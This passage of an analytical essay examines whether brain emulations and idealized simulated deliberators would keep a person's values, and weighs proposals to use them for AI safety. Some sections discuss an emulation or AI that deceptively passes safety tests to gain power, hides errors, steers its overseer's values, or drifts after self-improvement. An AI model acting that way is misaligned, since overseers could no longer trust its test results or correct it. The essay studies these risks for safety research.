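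Ana's testers should ask her how likely various changes in her values are, instead of asking for a single prediction. She could estimate how likely she is to care much less about honesty in ten years, or much more. The testers should probably allow for a wider range of change than she predicts, because her emulation might otherwise fail for changing as much as people normally do.

### Estimating a range from one life

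Even a wide spread is only Ana's opinion. The main practical objection to the range standard is that she has just one life, so nobody can observe what else she might have become. If the scan destroys her brain, nobody will even see how her life would have continued after it.

Evidence about similar people is the obvious substitute, but the answer depends on who counts as similar. The German activists came to care more about social order and tradition as they aged. In a three-year New Zealand study discussed by Smallenbroek and colleagues, people came to care less about them. An emulation that had become more conventional would therefore seem typical compared with the activists but unusual compared with the New Zealanders.

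A group's range can also be much wider than any member's. Half of a group might always keep their promises and the other half might never keep them, although no individual could do both. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) recommends that the variation between different versions of a brain model match the variation between animals of the same species. That is sensible for a model of the species, but an emulation of Ana should vary only as much as Ana could.

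Running Ana's emulation a thousand times would show only the range of what the emulation might become. If a fault had made it less sympathetic than Ana, every run would share that fault. Testers would do better to estimate Ana's range by combining evidence about similar people with her own history. If she kept her promises through a divorce, an illness and a year of unemployment, testers would have evidence of how she responds to pressure, which they couldn't get from studying other people. The estimate would be imprecise, but it could still reveal large faults. If few people like Ana stop caring about others within a month, but 40 out of 100 runs of her emulation do, engineers can conclude that something is wrong without knowing her exact range.

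### When the range includes cruelty

Under the weak version of the standard, a corrupt emulation passes if there is any chance that Ana would have been corrupted in the same way. The strong version is better because it limits how often the emulation may become corrupt. If Ana would become corrupt in 2 out of 100 possible futures, but her emulation becomes corrupt in 20 out of 100 runs, the emulation fails the strong version.

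But an emulation that becomes corrupt in 2% of runs matches Ana's own risk exactly, so the standard reproduces that risk without reducing it. Copying can also multiply the risk. If 100 copies develop independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will become corrupt. If they all do the same job under the same pressures, their outcomes may be correlated, so that usually none becomes corrupt but occasionally most do.

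One response is to exclude the bad paths, perhaps by requiring every change to have an acceptable cause. This might well produce a better emulation, but it would no longer have Ana's range, because Ana had no such protection. It seems clearer to use the range standard to judge whether the emulation is as corruptible as Ana, and then to decide separately whether a person that corruptible should have the job.

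### Speed, copying and the lack of a body

An emulation might run a thousand times faster than a brain, work alongside copies of itself, and have no biological body, which is unlike any human life so far. The formal version of the standard avoids part of this difficulty by comparing Ana and the emulation in the same environment. We can at least ask what Ana's brain would have done with the same inputs, but nobody has evidence of the answer.

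Comparing the emulation with an Ana who lived an ordinary life would be unfair. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (2022) lists three sources of change in adults' values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified: events in society such as wars and economic crises, physical decline with age, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. An emulation might never age or have children, so it would probably develop differently from Ana even if the scan had copied her perfectly.

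We can instead restrict the emulation to conditions that are closer to human experience.

| Unusual condition | Closest human evidence | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running much faster than a brain | Surveys that follow people's values for up to 26 years | A maximum amount of experienced time |
| Working with copies of itself | None for exact copies | One copy at a time |
| Having no biological body | Experiments on people deprived of sensation or movement | A virtual body with senses, movement and simulated body chemistry |

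Speed matters mainly because a fast emulation would soon pass the period our evidence covers. At a thousand times human speed, it would experience 18 years, the whole length of the German activists' study, in less than a week. The lack of a body could cause trouble sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom cite research in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Even with a virtual body, an emulation might be practically paralysed for months of experienced time while it adapted to a standard spinal cord in place of Ana's.

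A time limit would also make the emulation easier to build. Sandberg and Bostrom think that engineers could ignore the growth of new neurons if an emulation only had to be faithful for a few days. Zanichelli and colleagues grade emulations by whether they can learn over seconds, days or years, and by whether they behave correctly outside familiar conditions. A claim about Ana's range should also specify a period and a set of conditions. For example, one might claim that her emulation will stay close to her distribution for 30 days of experienced time, while doing office work with human colleagues and facing no temptation larger than a modest bribe.

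The simulation by García Alanis and colleagues provides some support for limits of this kind. They trained one model on systems they had pushed and another on systems they had left alone. Each model then had to adapt to new systems after only two to five measurements of each. The model trained on pushed systems was better at predicting how the new systems would respond to a push. It also coped with a push slightly stronger than any in its training, but the researchers claim no more than that. The test was easy because the systems were simple and the measurements had no errors. By analogy, seeing how Ana's emulation handles small bribes might help testers predict how it would handle a slightly larger one, but it would tell them little about how the emulation would behave in charge of an army.

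Strict limits also rule out some of the most interesting uses. An emulation that has to stop after 30 days can do accounting, but it can't spend a thousand years working out what people ought to value.

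## Christiano's simulated deliberator: values after long reflection

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed having a simulated person work out what people ought to value. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), a very powerful AI has to pursue whatever a particular person would decide on after thinking for an extremely long time under ideal conditions. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what to value, instead of giving it a list of values.

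The simulated person never has to do a job or keep a promise, and only their final answer counts. Christiano's proposal is an extreme version of the endorsement standard, because it depends on what Ana would stand by after thinking for thousands of years rather than for an afternoon.

### From one person to a goal for an AI

The proposal starts with a person, say Ana. Researchers collect detailed data about her and define "virtual Ana" as the simplest system that would match the data, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Nobody has to build this system because a precise definition is enough to specify it, just as "the billionth prime number" specifies one number whether or not anyone has calculated it.

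The definition then places virtual Ana in an imaginary environment with enormous computing power. She can copy herself, have the copies argue with one another, run any program she can write, and take as long as she likes. When she has finished, she enters her answer, a utility function, at a virtual terminal. This function scores how good each possible outcome is, and the AI's goal is to make that score as high as possible.

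The AI doesn't have to run the simulation either. It can estimate what virtual Ana would say, much as her friends might, and revise the estimate as it learns more. When Christiano shared the idea online, one commenter worried that the AI might use vast resources to improve its estimate. Another feared it would find a way to steer virtual Ana towards values that were easy to satisfy. A third replied that virtual Ana would have to avoid running or listening to the AI while she deliberated.

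Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Its attraction was that people facing a catastrophe could concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. One sceptic compared this to solving global warming by building a city on the moon whose inhabitants would work on the problem.

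### What Christiano changed

Christiano's later designs require less of the imaginary person. In one quoted in *Superintelligence 21*, an AI called Arthur serves a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh only has to judge actions, which is easier than producing a complete account of what is good. But Arthur may pass over an excellent action because Hugh could not have foreseen its benefits.

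In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano states the original idea more compactly. Let U(w) be how good Ana would judge a world w to be after idealized reflection. An AI could choose the action that gives the highest expected value of U(w), or it could use a rating U′(a) of the action a itself. He leaves open whether the second method is a satisfactory substitute for the first.

He later rewrote the definition so that it relied on people living in the real world under an AI's protection, who could pass difficult questions on to slightly later versions of themselves. He did this partly because an AI capable of seizing power might still be unable to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, and partly because people in the unfamiliar environment it described might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. A weakness of the new version is that later people who realise something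 went wrong early on may prefer to keep quiet, because if they report it, the AI will choose a different future in which they never exist.

Another researcher suggested dropping the imaginary environment and inferring the utility function that best explains a person as an intelligent agent. Christiano answered with the example of a committee that hasn't yet agreed on a compromise. The compromise can't be inferred from the committee's past decisions, so the only way to find it may be to work out how the committee would deliberate. The same applies to Ana if she hasn't resolved a conflict between her desires.

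### A small bias over many steps

Christiano has not worried much about fidelity. When someone objected that minds are fragile, he answered that this makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly wrong model soon makes bad predictions and observers can reject it. That is a good reply for faults that show up in the data, but an error in how virtual Ana weighs reasons could be too small to affect anything the researchers observed and still determine her final answer.

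Suppose Ana gives equal weight to loyalty to her family and impartial concern for strangers, and would continue to do so however long she thought. Virtual Ana starts with the same weights. Each time she reconsiders them, however, a modelling error raises the ratio of impartiality to loyalty by 0.1%, so that after n steps the ratio is

1.001ⁿ.

Suppose also that both put family first unless impartiality weighs more than twice as much as loyalty. They will make the same choice for 693 steps and different choices from then on, so a test that ended after 600 steps would show no difference in their choices. If virtual Ana reconsiders the matter once an hour for eight hours a day, she will reach step 694 in under three months.

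This assumes that reflection leaves the accumulated error alone. Reflection might also reduce it, if virtual Ana's memories of her parents keep drawing her back towards the old balance, or enlarge it, if each conclusion becomes a premise for the next. To compare these possibilities, let eₙ be the logarithm of the ratio after n steps, so that it is 0 when the two weights are equal. Then

eₙ₊₁ = (1 + k)eₙ + 0.001,

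where k is the fraction by which reflection enlarges the existing error at each step, or reduces it if k is negative. The table shows impartiality's share of the total weight. For the real Ana, it is always 50%.

| Effect of reflection on the error | After 100 steps | After 700 steps | After 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 52% | 67% | 99% |
| Reduces it by 1% a step (k = −0.01) | 52% | 52% | 52% |
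| Enlarges it by 1% a step (k = 0.01) | 54% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even a weak tendency to return to the old balance makes the fault almost harmless, while an equally weak tendency to move away from it lets the fault determine the outcome. After 100 steps, the three cases are hard to tell apart. The correction also has to lead back to Ana's balance. If the fault affects what virtual Ana finds moving, reflection may repeatedly return her to the wrong balance.

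Copies could check each other's work. In one scheme from a later online discussion, a supervising copy stays outside a locked room while other copies explore a risky line of thought. The supervisor reads their conclusion only if they all pass a lie-detector test on whether they came across any dangerous ideas. This might well catch a copy that had gone insane, but a thousand copies with the same 0.1% bias would agree with one another and not notice the bias.

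### Ku's rational utility function

June Ku, who researches metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true), thinks even accurate emulations might go wrong. Ku argues in *25 Min Talk on Metaethical AI with Questions from Stuart* that simulating a whole person reproduces their biases along with their reasoning. The emulations could remain stuck in their moral blind spots, lose their sanity in strange circumstances, or gradually turn into people with different values. Ku would rather identify how a person reasons about values and extrapolate from that alone.

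Ku's method assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it, so nobody can carry it out. Given such a model, an AI would look for a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the causal processes in Ana's brain, describes her behaviour compactly, and makes her out to be as reasonable as possible, a requirement philosophers call "charity". The AI would then interpret the algorithm's contents, starting with sensations and building up to beliefs and desires about the outside world.

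Some of those contents are higher-order criteria, which are for deciding what to value or how to decide, rather than what to do. Ana's "rational utility function" is the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it satisfied these criteria better, without distortions. A distortion is a change in her values from any other cause, such as noise, bias or mere association.

The charity requirement assumes that people are reasonable to some degree. This assumption lets us rule out the possibility that Ana perversely longs to lie, which we could not rule out by observing her, however long we watched.

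With this definition, the endorsement standard becomes a formula. If R(x) is the rational utility function of a brain or emulation x, an emulation has kept Ana's values when

R(emulation) = R(Ana),

or when the two are close enough. An emulation that has become selfish through a year of flattery could still pass, provided its higher-order criteria are intact and don't count flattery as a reason. If a faulty component has changed the criteria themselves, the emulation could fail even though it imitates Ana perfectly in everyday life. The method therefore tolerates some errors in appetites and habits, but requires great accuracy in whatever part of the mind settles what to value. Nobody knows whether those functions are separate enough in the brain for engineers to give one of them special care.

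A commenter objected that what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste, and that people's distortions account for much of their individuality. Ku replied that a higher-order criterion never counts as a distortion, even when other criteria overrule it, and that people's criteria probably overlap a good deal without being identical. If Ana's grudge against her former business partner rests on her conviction that some betrayals are unforgivable, the method should give it weight. If she merely associates him with a miserable year, the method should remove the grudge, though Ana might feel that she had lost something of her own.

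Ku's method also uses some simulation. Ku first tried to extract the criteria from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think the brain was too messy for this. The current method simulates many ways the decision process might continue and combines the results through a kind of parliament. To keep the continuations from becoming different people, Ku adds a measure called "agential identity", which is higher when there is less distortion. This may be safer than letting a whole person deliberate for centuries, but small errors could still build up in every continuation.

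Wei Dai, who has written on philosophical problems in AI safety, asked Ku what would happen to people who want to freeze their moral views because they are competing for status. Ku answered that the method would ignore such influences unless the person endorsed them by their own standards for reflection. Wei Dai also said Christiano's proposal had the advantage of depending less on a particular theory of ethics.

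### Whether one person's reflection converges

Christiano wants the deliberation to continue until it converges, meaning that further thought would no longer change the answer much. Whether it would ever converge depends partly on what values are. Wei Dai has listed six possible views on this, and three of them give very different accounts of what a long reflection would achieve.

| View | Result of a long reflection | What it implies for an emulation |
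|---|---|---|
| There are facts about how to turn vague feelings and drives into consistent preferences | The right answer, if the person is a good enough philosopher | Even a perfect copy may lack the ability or interest to find it |
| There are no such facts, but each person's reflection settles on one answer | That person's real values | Running an accurate copy may be the only way to find them |
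| There are no such facts, and a person's reflection need not settle on one answer | One of several possible answers | Each run may give a different answer |

Christiano's proposal works best if the second view is right. One supporter of using emulations to make AI safe told Wei Dai that it basically was. The supporter added that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so that finding them requires running the mind, but wasn't sure that everyone's values settle into a single equilibrium. Wei Dai objected to basing a safety plan on any of these views while philosophers disagree so widely and are unlikely to agree soon. If an emulation controlled the resources of whole galaxies, a philosophical mistake could have terrible consequences.

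In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more doubtful about convergence. He had been inclined to think that people should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. That view is close to the ideal-adviser theories of Railton and others, and it faces a problem if there are many ways to idealize the same person.

To show how far idealization might lead, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny, non-conscious machines, for reasons the ordinary Joe can't understand. Galaxy Joe says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The ordinary Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something wonderful or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact of the matter.

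Carlsmith also gives a more ordinary example, a novel that turns altruists into egoists without any false statements or errors of logic. An altruist who learns about this effect before reading the novel may see it as brainwashing, but will see it as a revelation afterwards. Giving the altruist "full information" seems to require having them read the novel, and its effect could depend on what they have read before.

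Here is a simple model of how the order could matter. Ana's view is a score from −1 (family always comes first) to 1 (strict impartiality), and she starts at 0. Book A argues for impartiality and raises her score by 0.4, but has no effect if her score is below −0.2, because she then finds the argument cold. Book B argues for loyalty and lowers her score by 0.4, but has no effect if her score is above 0.2, because she then finds the argument sentimental. She finishes at 0.4 if she reads A first and at −0.4 if she reads B first, even though she knows the same arguments in both cases. Rereading both books only moves the two versions of her further apart.

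Nobody knows whether centuries of real reflection would work like this. People sometimes go back to a book they once dismissed, and virtual Ana would have time to do so. Carlsmith calls this an empirical question, and guesses that where someone ends up depends a fair amount on where they start.

Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing the best reflection procedure for Ana. Facts about the world don't determine how much weight she should give to intuition or to elegant principles. Her present preferences about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. Asking what procedure she would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Her approval of the procedure afterward isn't enough either, since a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help. If ten copies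 think for a thousand years, Carlsmith wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

In reply, Christiano agreed that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but defended it as a practical guide. People could take small steps, such as removing the threat of extinction or destructive conflict, and at each stage trust their slightly improved selves to choose the next step better than they could. This is more modest than the 2012 proposal and quite plausible for the first few steps. Christiano conceded that this leaves hard questions about which kinds of idealization are best. He also pointed out that a person isn't a single coherent agent, so even an early step can change the balance between conflicting desires, just as the first book in the two-book model matters more than everything after it.

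### When the original has several possible endpoints

The endorsement standard assumes a single set of values, O, for the emulation to match. If Ana's reflection could lead her to any of several sets of values, O₁, O₂ and so on, the one she reaches may depend on what she happens to read first. An emulation that reaches O₂ would then match Ana if she also reached O₂, but not if she reached O₁.

Fixing the conditions in advance would help a little. Testers could specify a reading list, its order and a time limit, then compare what Ana and her emulation would each conclude. Ana could choose the list before the scan. But if a different list would have led her to a different conclusion, a match would show only that the copy responds to this list as she would, not that the conclusion is her one true set of values.

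The range standard can handle several endpoints by comparing how likely each one is. Suppose Ana would become impartial in 60 out of 100 reflections, each with a different random reading order, and would put family first in the other 40. A single run of her emulation that ends with family first is no cause for concern. If 90 out of 100 runs end that way, something is wrong, because Ana's own count would typically differ from 40 by only about 5. An emulation that matches Ana's frequencies has kept her way of reflecting, even though its runs disagree.

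Ana can't repeat her reflection, so the most testers could do is watch how she responds to a few difficult arguments in the months before the scan, then check whether the emulation responds similarly from a saved state. Similar responses would be reasonable evidence about the early steps, but the table of growing errors shows that early steps may be weak evidence about later ones.

Matching the frequencies also doesn't settle which endpoint an AI should pursue. The AI could choose one at random or let the different versions of Ana vote, but someone would then have to choose the voting rule.

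Carlsmith suggests that disagreement between a person's possible selves may matter less if they agree on enough. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. Similarly, an AI could act only on conclusions that nearly all of virtual Ana's reflections reach, whatever order she reads things in. That would rule out many disasters and leave the contested questions open.

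## Three arguments that emulations would be safe, and the standard each needs

Christiano's virtual Ana only has to think and enter an answer, but most people who hope that emulations will make the world safer want them to build an AI, look after their originals, or become superintelligent themselves. The arguments for these plans rely on different premises about the emulation's values, and some plans would do far more harm than others if their premise were false.

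### Emulations as a known quantity

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon treats emulations as a stepping stone. Emulated researchers could develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as versatile as a person, faster than human researchers could. A world with emulations would therefore soon turn into something else, and the hope is that it would turn into something better than we would otherwise get. The argument runs roughly as follows:

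1. Most possible values would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the world in ways that kill us, and it is hard to design an AI with values that wouldn't.
2. Emulations copy particular people, so they are a "relatively known quantity" and "have our values".
3. We can therefore prepare safety measures before emulations exist, test each one repeatedly from the same starting state, and give it a carefully limited role.
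4. Emulations can run much faster than people, so a project that is ahead of its rivals could use them to do far more safety work before the rivals catch up.

Therefore, emulations are a safer base for building AI than human researchers in an arms race.

The premise about values is ambiguous, because "our values" could mean the values of the person in the scanner or values that nearly all people share. A faithful copy of a tyrant has the tyrant's values but perhaps few of the shared ones. Salamon seems aware of this and qualifies the claim that emulations care about us with a "maybe" and a picture of marching soldiers.

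No single emulation would have much power from day to day, but together they would design something that might be very powerful. The choice standard would be enough for one day's research. Testers could check, for example, whether the emulation reports a flaw in its own design as readily as Ana would. But Salamon imagines a project with a four-year lead that runs its emulations a thousand times faster than a brain, which gives them 4,000 years. The argument needs the range standard for a period that long, which is about 150 times as long as the longest surveys of how people's values change.

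Restarting the emulations from a saved state would help. If engineers replaced each copy with a fresh one after 30 days of work, 4,000 years of work would take nearly 49,000 shifts, each starting with Ana's values. But each new copy would also receive a growing set of notes from earlier copies, which it would have every reason to trust. The project could therefore go badly wrong because of the notes, even if no copy's values changed.

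Salamon also warns that competition can destroy values. Suppose 90% of a company's emulations are careful and 10% are careless, and the careless ones get 20% more done. Each month the company replaces its whole staff with new copies, in proportion to how much work each kind did. After 13 months, most of the emulations are careless. Checking the copies against any of the four standards would not reveal this change, because every copy still has its original's values. Salamon and Shulman's argument therefore also needs a premise about who decides which emulations to copy.

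### Emulations that care about their originals

The author of the 2025 online proposal, who said that people usually endorse how their values change, begins with an existence proof. If someone scanned your brain and ran the copy faster, it would be more capable than you and might still want what you want. A less intelligent agent and a more intelligent one can therefore have nearly the same aims, at least in principle. The proposal distinguishes two claims about this:

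- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely as the agent of the wishes the original had before the scan.

The author is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not others. The full argument is:

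1. An emulation of a suitable person would serve that person's wishes, or at least protect them.
2. The emulation could become more capable than the person by running faster.
3. It is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build a more capable system that serves someone unless it contains an emulation of them.

Therefore, people who want a powerful AI to serve them should have themselves emulated.

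The proposal allows emulations to have very different amounts of power. Its author would like to live in a world of many competing emulations, where presumably none would be in charge. In an example at the other extreme, one emulation has taken control of the world and uses that control to guard its original.

Even a faithful copy may fail the first premise, because many values refer to the person who has them. Philosophers call these values indexical. Ana wants to keep her house and see her own children every day. If her emulation has inherited these wishes, it wants the house for itself and wants to see the children itself. The emulation meets the choice standard, since both would choose alike in the same situation, but they may still end up in court against each other. The endorsement standard has the same problem, because both might stand by their own claims on reflection.

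The approval standard comes closest to what the strong claim needs, provided Ana judges how the emulation's values would lead it to treat her. For the weak claim, testers could ask Ana about her own choice dispositions: if you woke up as the emulation, would you protect the woman who still had your body? The proposal's author expects to pass this test and half-seriously practises for it by not squashing bugs. But it is easy to promise this before you have had any reason to fight the person you would be protecting.

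The author admits that an emulation would tend to drift away from its original and would have to keep studying the original to go on serving them. The author suspects that under most conditions strong sufficiency would eventually decay into weak sufficiency or something worse. This would happen sooner in a faster emulation. If people's values wandered at random, the typical change would grow with the square root of time, so if an emulation ran a thousand times faster than Ana, its values would typically change about 32 times (√1,000) as much as hers. Both could stay within the range of people Ana might have become and still end up with little in common, so the range standard allows the drift that this argument has to rule out.

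The author's plan also doesn't match the premise, because upload sufficiency is a claim about a true copy and the plan would at first produce a trained imitation. The author wants to start before brain scanners are ready, by training a model to predict someone's actions from recordings of their brain. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, one participant considers training on brain activity only a little better than training on words, because the model might still go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

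### Making a superintelligence from an upload

An older online proposal goes further and would turn an upload into a superintelligence. Researchers would make many copies of an emulated brain, change each one slightly at random, keep those that did best on tests of intelligence, and repeat the process. The argument is:

1. An upload starts with human values.
2. Researchers can make it more intelligent without corrupting those values too much.
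3. At some point it becomes intelligent enough to improve itself with little further corruption.
4. A superintelligence with slightly corrupted human values would be much better than one with alien values.

Therefore, a superintelligence made from an upload is safer than one designed from scratch.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation could make itself more intelligent and then perhaps protect humanity from AI, but predicts that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems in building one would do harm.

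The argument depends mostly on its second premise, and of the four standards, only the endorsement standard could support that premise. Ana has never made a choice with a mind like the superintelligence's, so there are no choice dispositions to compare. No human life leads to such a mind, so the result is outside her range. She could approve it beforehand, but she would hardly know what she was approving. Under the endorsement standard, the superintelligence must endorse what Ana would endorse after ideal reflection, and nobody can check this by asking her.

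How much corruption is too much also depends on its kind. One commenter thought the procedure would most likely produce a mind that still enjoyed company and power, and perhaps cruelty, but had lost its compassion. The author replied that changing the weights of someone's goals does much less damage than removing a goal. Suppose a mind that controls a galaxy divides its resources equally between its own pleasures and other people's welfare. If the share for other people falls to 40%, the mind can still give everyone an excellent life, but if it falls to zero, other people get nothing.

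The proposal works only if the upload learns to control its own drift before too much of its original values is lost. Suppose this takes 50 rounds of improvement. If each round preserves 99% of the upload's concern for others, 61% is left at the end; if each preserves 95%, only 8% is left. Nobody knows the number of rounds or the rate of loss. Once the upload could control its drift, it would presumably protect the values it had then rather than Ana's, unless one of them was a wish to recover what it had lost. The author suggests long pauses between rounds, or stopping early and asking the slightly improved minds to design a safe AI from scratch. Both require restraint from everyone who has the technology, so the author would prefer strict regulation or a monopoly.

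### When safety does not require the same values

Many uses of an emulation are less ambitious. If a bank wants Ana's emulation to check outgoing payments for fraud, it doesn't matter whether the emulation still gives to charity. It only has to be no more dangerous than someone the bank already trusts with the job. Let B be a harmful event, such as a large theft, and e the circumstances of the work. If P(B|e) is the probability of B when the trusted person does the job, and Q(B|e) is the probability when the emulation does it, the condition is

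Q(B|e) ≤ P(B|e) + ε

for every harmful event on an agreed list and every set of circumstances in which the bank will use the emulation.

This condition is one-sided. It allows the emulation to be more timid, more honest or duller than Ana, whereas the choice standard penalises any difference from her. An emulation may pass even if it has lost most of her values, and the trusted person doesn't have to be Ana. A perfect emulation of an embezzler fails.

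Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends a similar view of AI in general. An AI that pursues long-term goals with unlimited power would need almost exactly the right values, because its power would make small errors disastrous. But an AI that follows instructions mainly has to reject opportunities to go rogue, and its reasons for rejecting them can be quite unlike a person's. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises pictures of cats, which people can rely on for ordinary purposes even though it makes some mistakes that no human would. Carlsmith also calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in machines more intelligent than we are.

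*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proved that a learner can satisfy something like the one-sided condition. The learner imitates a person by watching them and keeping a list of plausible models of how they behave. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

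Suppose the program has two plausible models of Ana. One gives her a 70% chance of approving a payment and a 30% chance of refusing it, and the other gives her a 50% chance of each. The program approves the payment 50% of the time, refuses it 30% of the time, and asks Ana the remaining 20% of the time. If either model gives a 0% chance that she would send the money to her own account, the program will never send it there on its own.

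Cohen and colleagues showed that if an event would have been unlikely with the person acting the whole time, its probability with the program acting instead has an upper limit. They also showed that the program needs to ask the person for help less and less often. In a small simulation of a travel agency with very fussy clients, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proof assumes that one of the models the program starts with correctly describes how the person behaves. It also assumes that the person can answer, but Ana can't if the scan has destroyed her brain.

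A follow-up paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explains why the caution matters when an AI seeks rewards but must stay close to an imitation of a trusted person. An ordinary imitator rules out only what the person is known never to do, so the AI has a lot of freedom in unfamiliar situations. The cautious version follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". But the paper describes the cautious imitator as intractable, meaning that computing its choices would take far too long.

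Engineers could still use the idea when a scan leaves three plausible ways of filling a gap. They could build all three versions of Ana's emulation and allow an action only when all three agree. This would triple the cost, and it wouldn't help if all three had the same fault.

| Use of the emulation | What it could do if its values were wrong | Is the one-sided condition enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking payments for a day, then restarting | Let some fraud through | Yes |
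| Managing Ana's estate for ten years | Spend her money on things she would have hated | Only to prevent theft and fraud, since Ana also wants it to follow her wishes |
| Choosing the values of a new AI | Pass on a mistake to everything the AI does | No, because an honest mistake could be as bad as a betrayal |
| Becoming a superintelligence | Anything | No, because no trusted person has held such power |

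The condition compares the emulation with a trusted person in the same circumstances. If nobody has ever been in those circumstances, as in the last row, P(B|e) is unknown, which limits the condition's use.

### What 3,000 successful tests would show

Suppose testers give Ana's emulation 3,000 independent opportunities to do something seriously harmful, and it never does. If its failure rate is p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.001, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

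This is an impressive record for one employee. But if many copies of the emulation make 100,000 comparable decisions, a failure rate just under 0.1% would still mean about 100 failures. To be confident that the expected number is below one, the testers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers staged 30 situations and restarted the emulation 100 times in each, it might do nearly the same thing all 100 times. They would then have only about 30 independent trials, and could only say that the failure rate is below about 10%. Copies can also fail together in use, because a message that can corrupt Ana's emulation may corrupt every copy that reads it.

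In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to make a language model fail, rather than just counting failures. They could do this even when the probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This method would suit an emulation, because testers could restart it many times in each situation. But the forecasts are for more situations of the same kind, and an emulation's worst situation may be of a kind that testers cannot stage.

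Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really go rogue and succeed. Testers avoid creating them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that safety therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over from safe inputs to dangerous ones on the first attempt that matters.

It might not carry over to Ana's emulation for several reasons. Small bribes are a poor guide to great temptations, and an hour in a simulated president's office can't show how ten years of being obeyed and flattered would change the emulation. The emulation might also want power and understand that it will get more by passing the tests. Suppose testers think there is a one in 20 chance that it is doing this. It would pass all 3,000 tests in either case, so the chance would still be one in 20 afterward.

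### Dangerous people and dangerous power

Even if these tests could establish that an emulation was a perfect copy, it would be only as safe as its original. *3. Uploading*, part of a series of online essays on AI and ethics, argues that people confuse having human values with caring about other people's values. Stalin had human desires, but this didn't benefit Soviet citizens. The essay also cites the invention of locks as evidence that people's interests don't naturally fit together. It concludes that uploading people before solving AI alignment would be more dangerous than AI without uploading, because uploads would compete to improve themselves and the winner might rule everyone else, including the other uploads. It proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the most intelligent upload, but anyone who could build such an AI would have little need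 for emulations to make AI safe.

Someone who seems decent may also change once they have power. *3. Uploading* points out that few autocrats have served their citizens well, but concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample. People who fight their way to the top of a country probably differed from Ana before they got there. Still, Ana's honesty at work is poor evidence of what she would do if nobody could dismiss her, and the same uncertainty would apply to a faithful emulation of her.

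One reply is to choose the originals carefully. The 2025 proposal suggests selecting the first few groups partly for their ability to think well about philosophical questions. Wei Dai answered that such people would not be representative, since they would be disproportionately atheists, for example, and that many others would object to giving them so much influence. The older proposal raises another problem, because the first scans will probably be risky and destructive, so the volunteers may be unusually fond of risk. Anyone who agrees to improve themselves by random changes must also be willing to create many damaged copies of their own mind, and neither trait is desirable in someone trusted to protect humanity.

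Another reply is to emulate many different people. The 2025 proposal calls for more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if a few turn out to be evil, the others can band together against them, as people do now. Whether this works depends on how much one emulation can do alone. Suppose 2% of carefully chosen people would become dangerous if they had great power. If a project emulates 11 of them, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 20%. If any one of them could cause a catastrophe, emulating only one person would have been safer. But if anything important needs approval from six of the 11, the chance that dangerous people have a majority is less than one in 30 million.

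That figure depends on each person becoming dangerous independently, but power might tempt them all similarly. It also depends on nobody getting around the voting rule, perhaps by copying themselves. Still, a group of different people with divided powers seems much safer than one exceptionally good person. Eleven copies of Ana would provide hardly any of this protection.

### The 2026 memo's objections

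*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls the safety case for emulations weak. It argues that an emulation would probably not be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can see more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more work into aligning and testing them. According to the memo, a scan might well produce someone who is effectively drunk or insane, and even a perfect copy might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances. The memo also expresses little confidence in turning an upload into a superintelligence, because raising someone's intelligence would be a much larger change than the small chemical differences that already affect personality.

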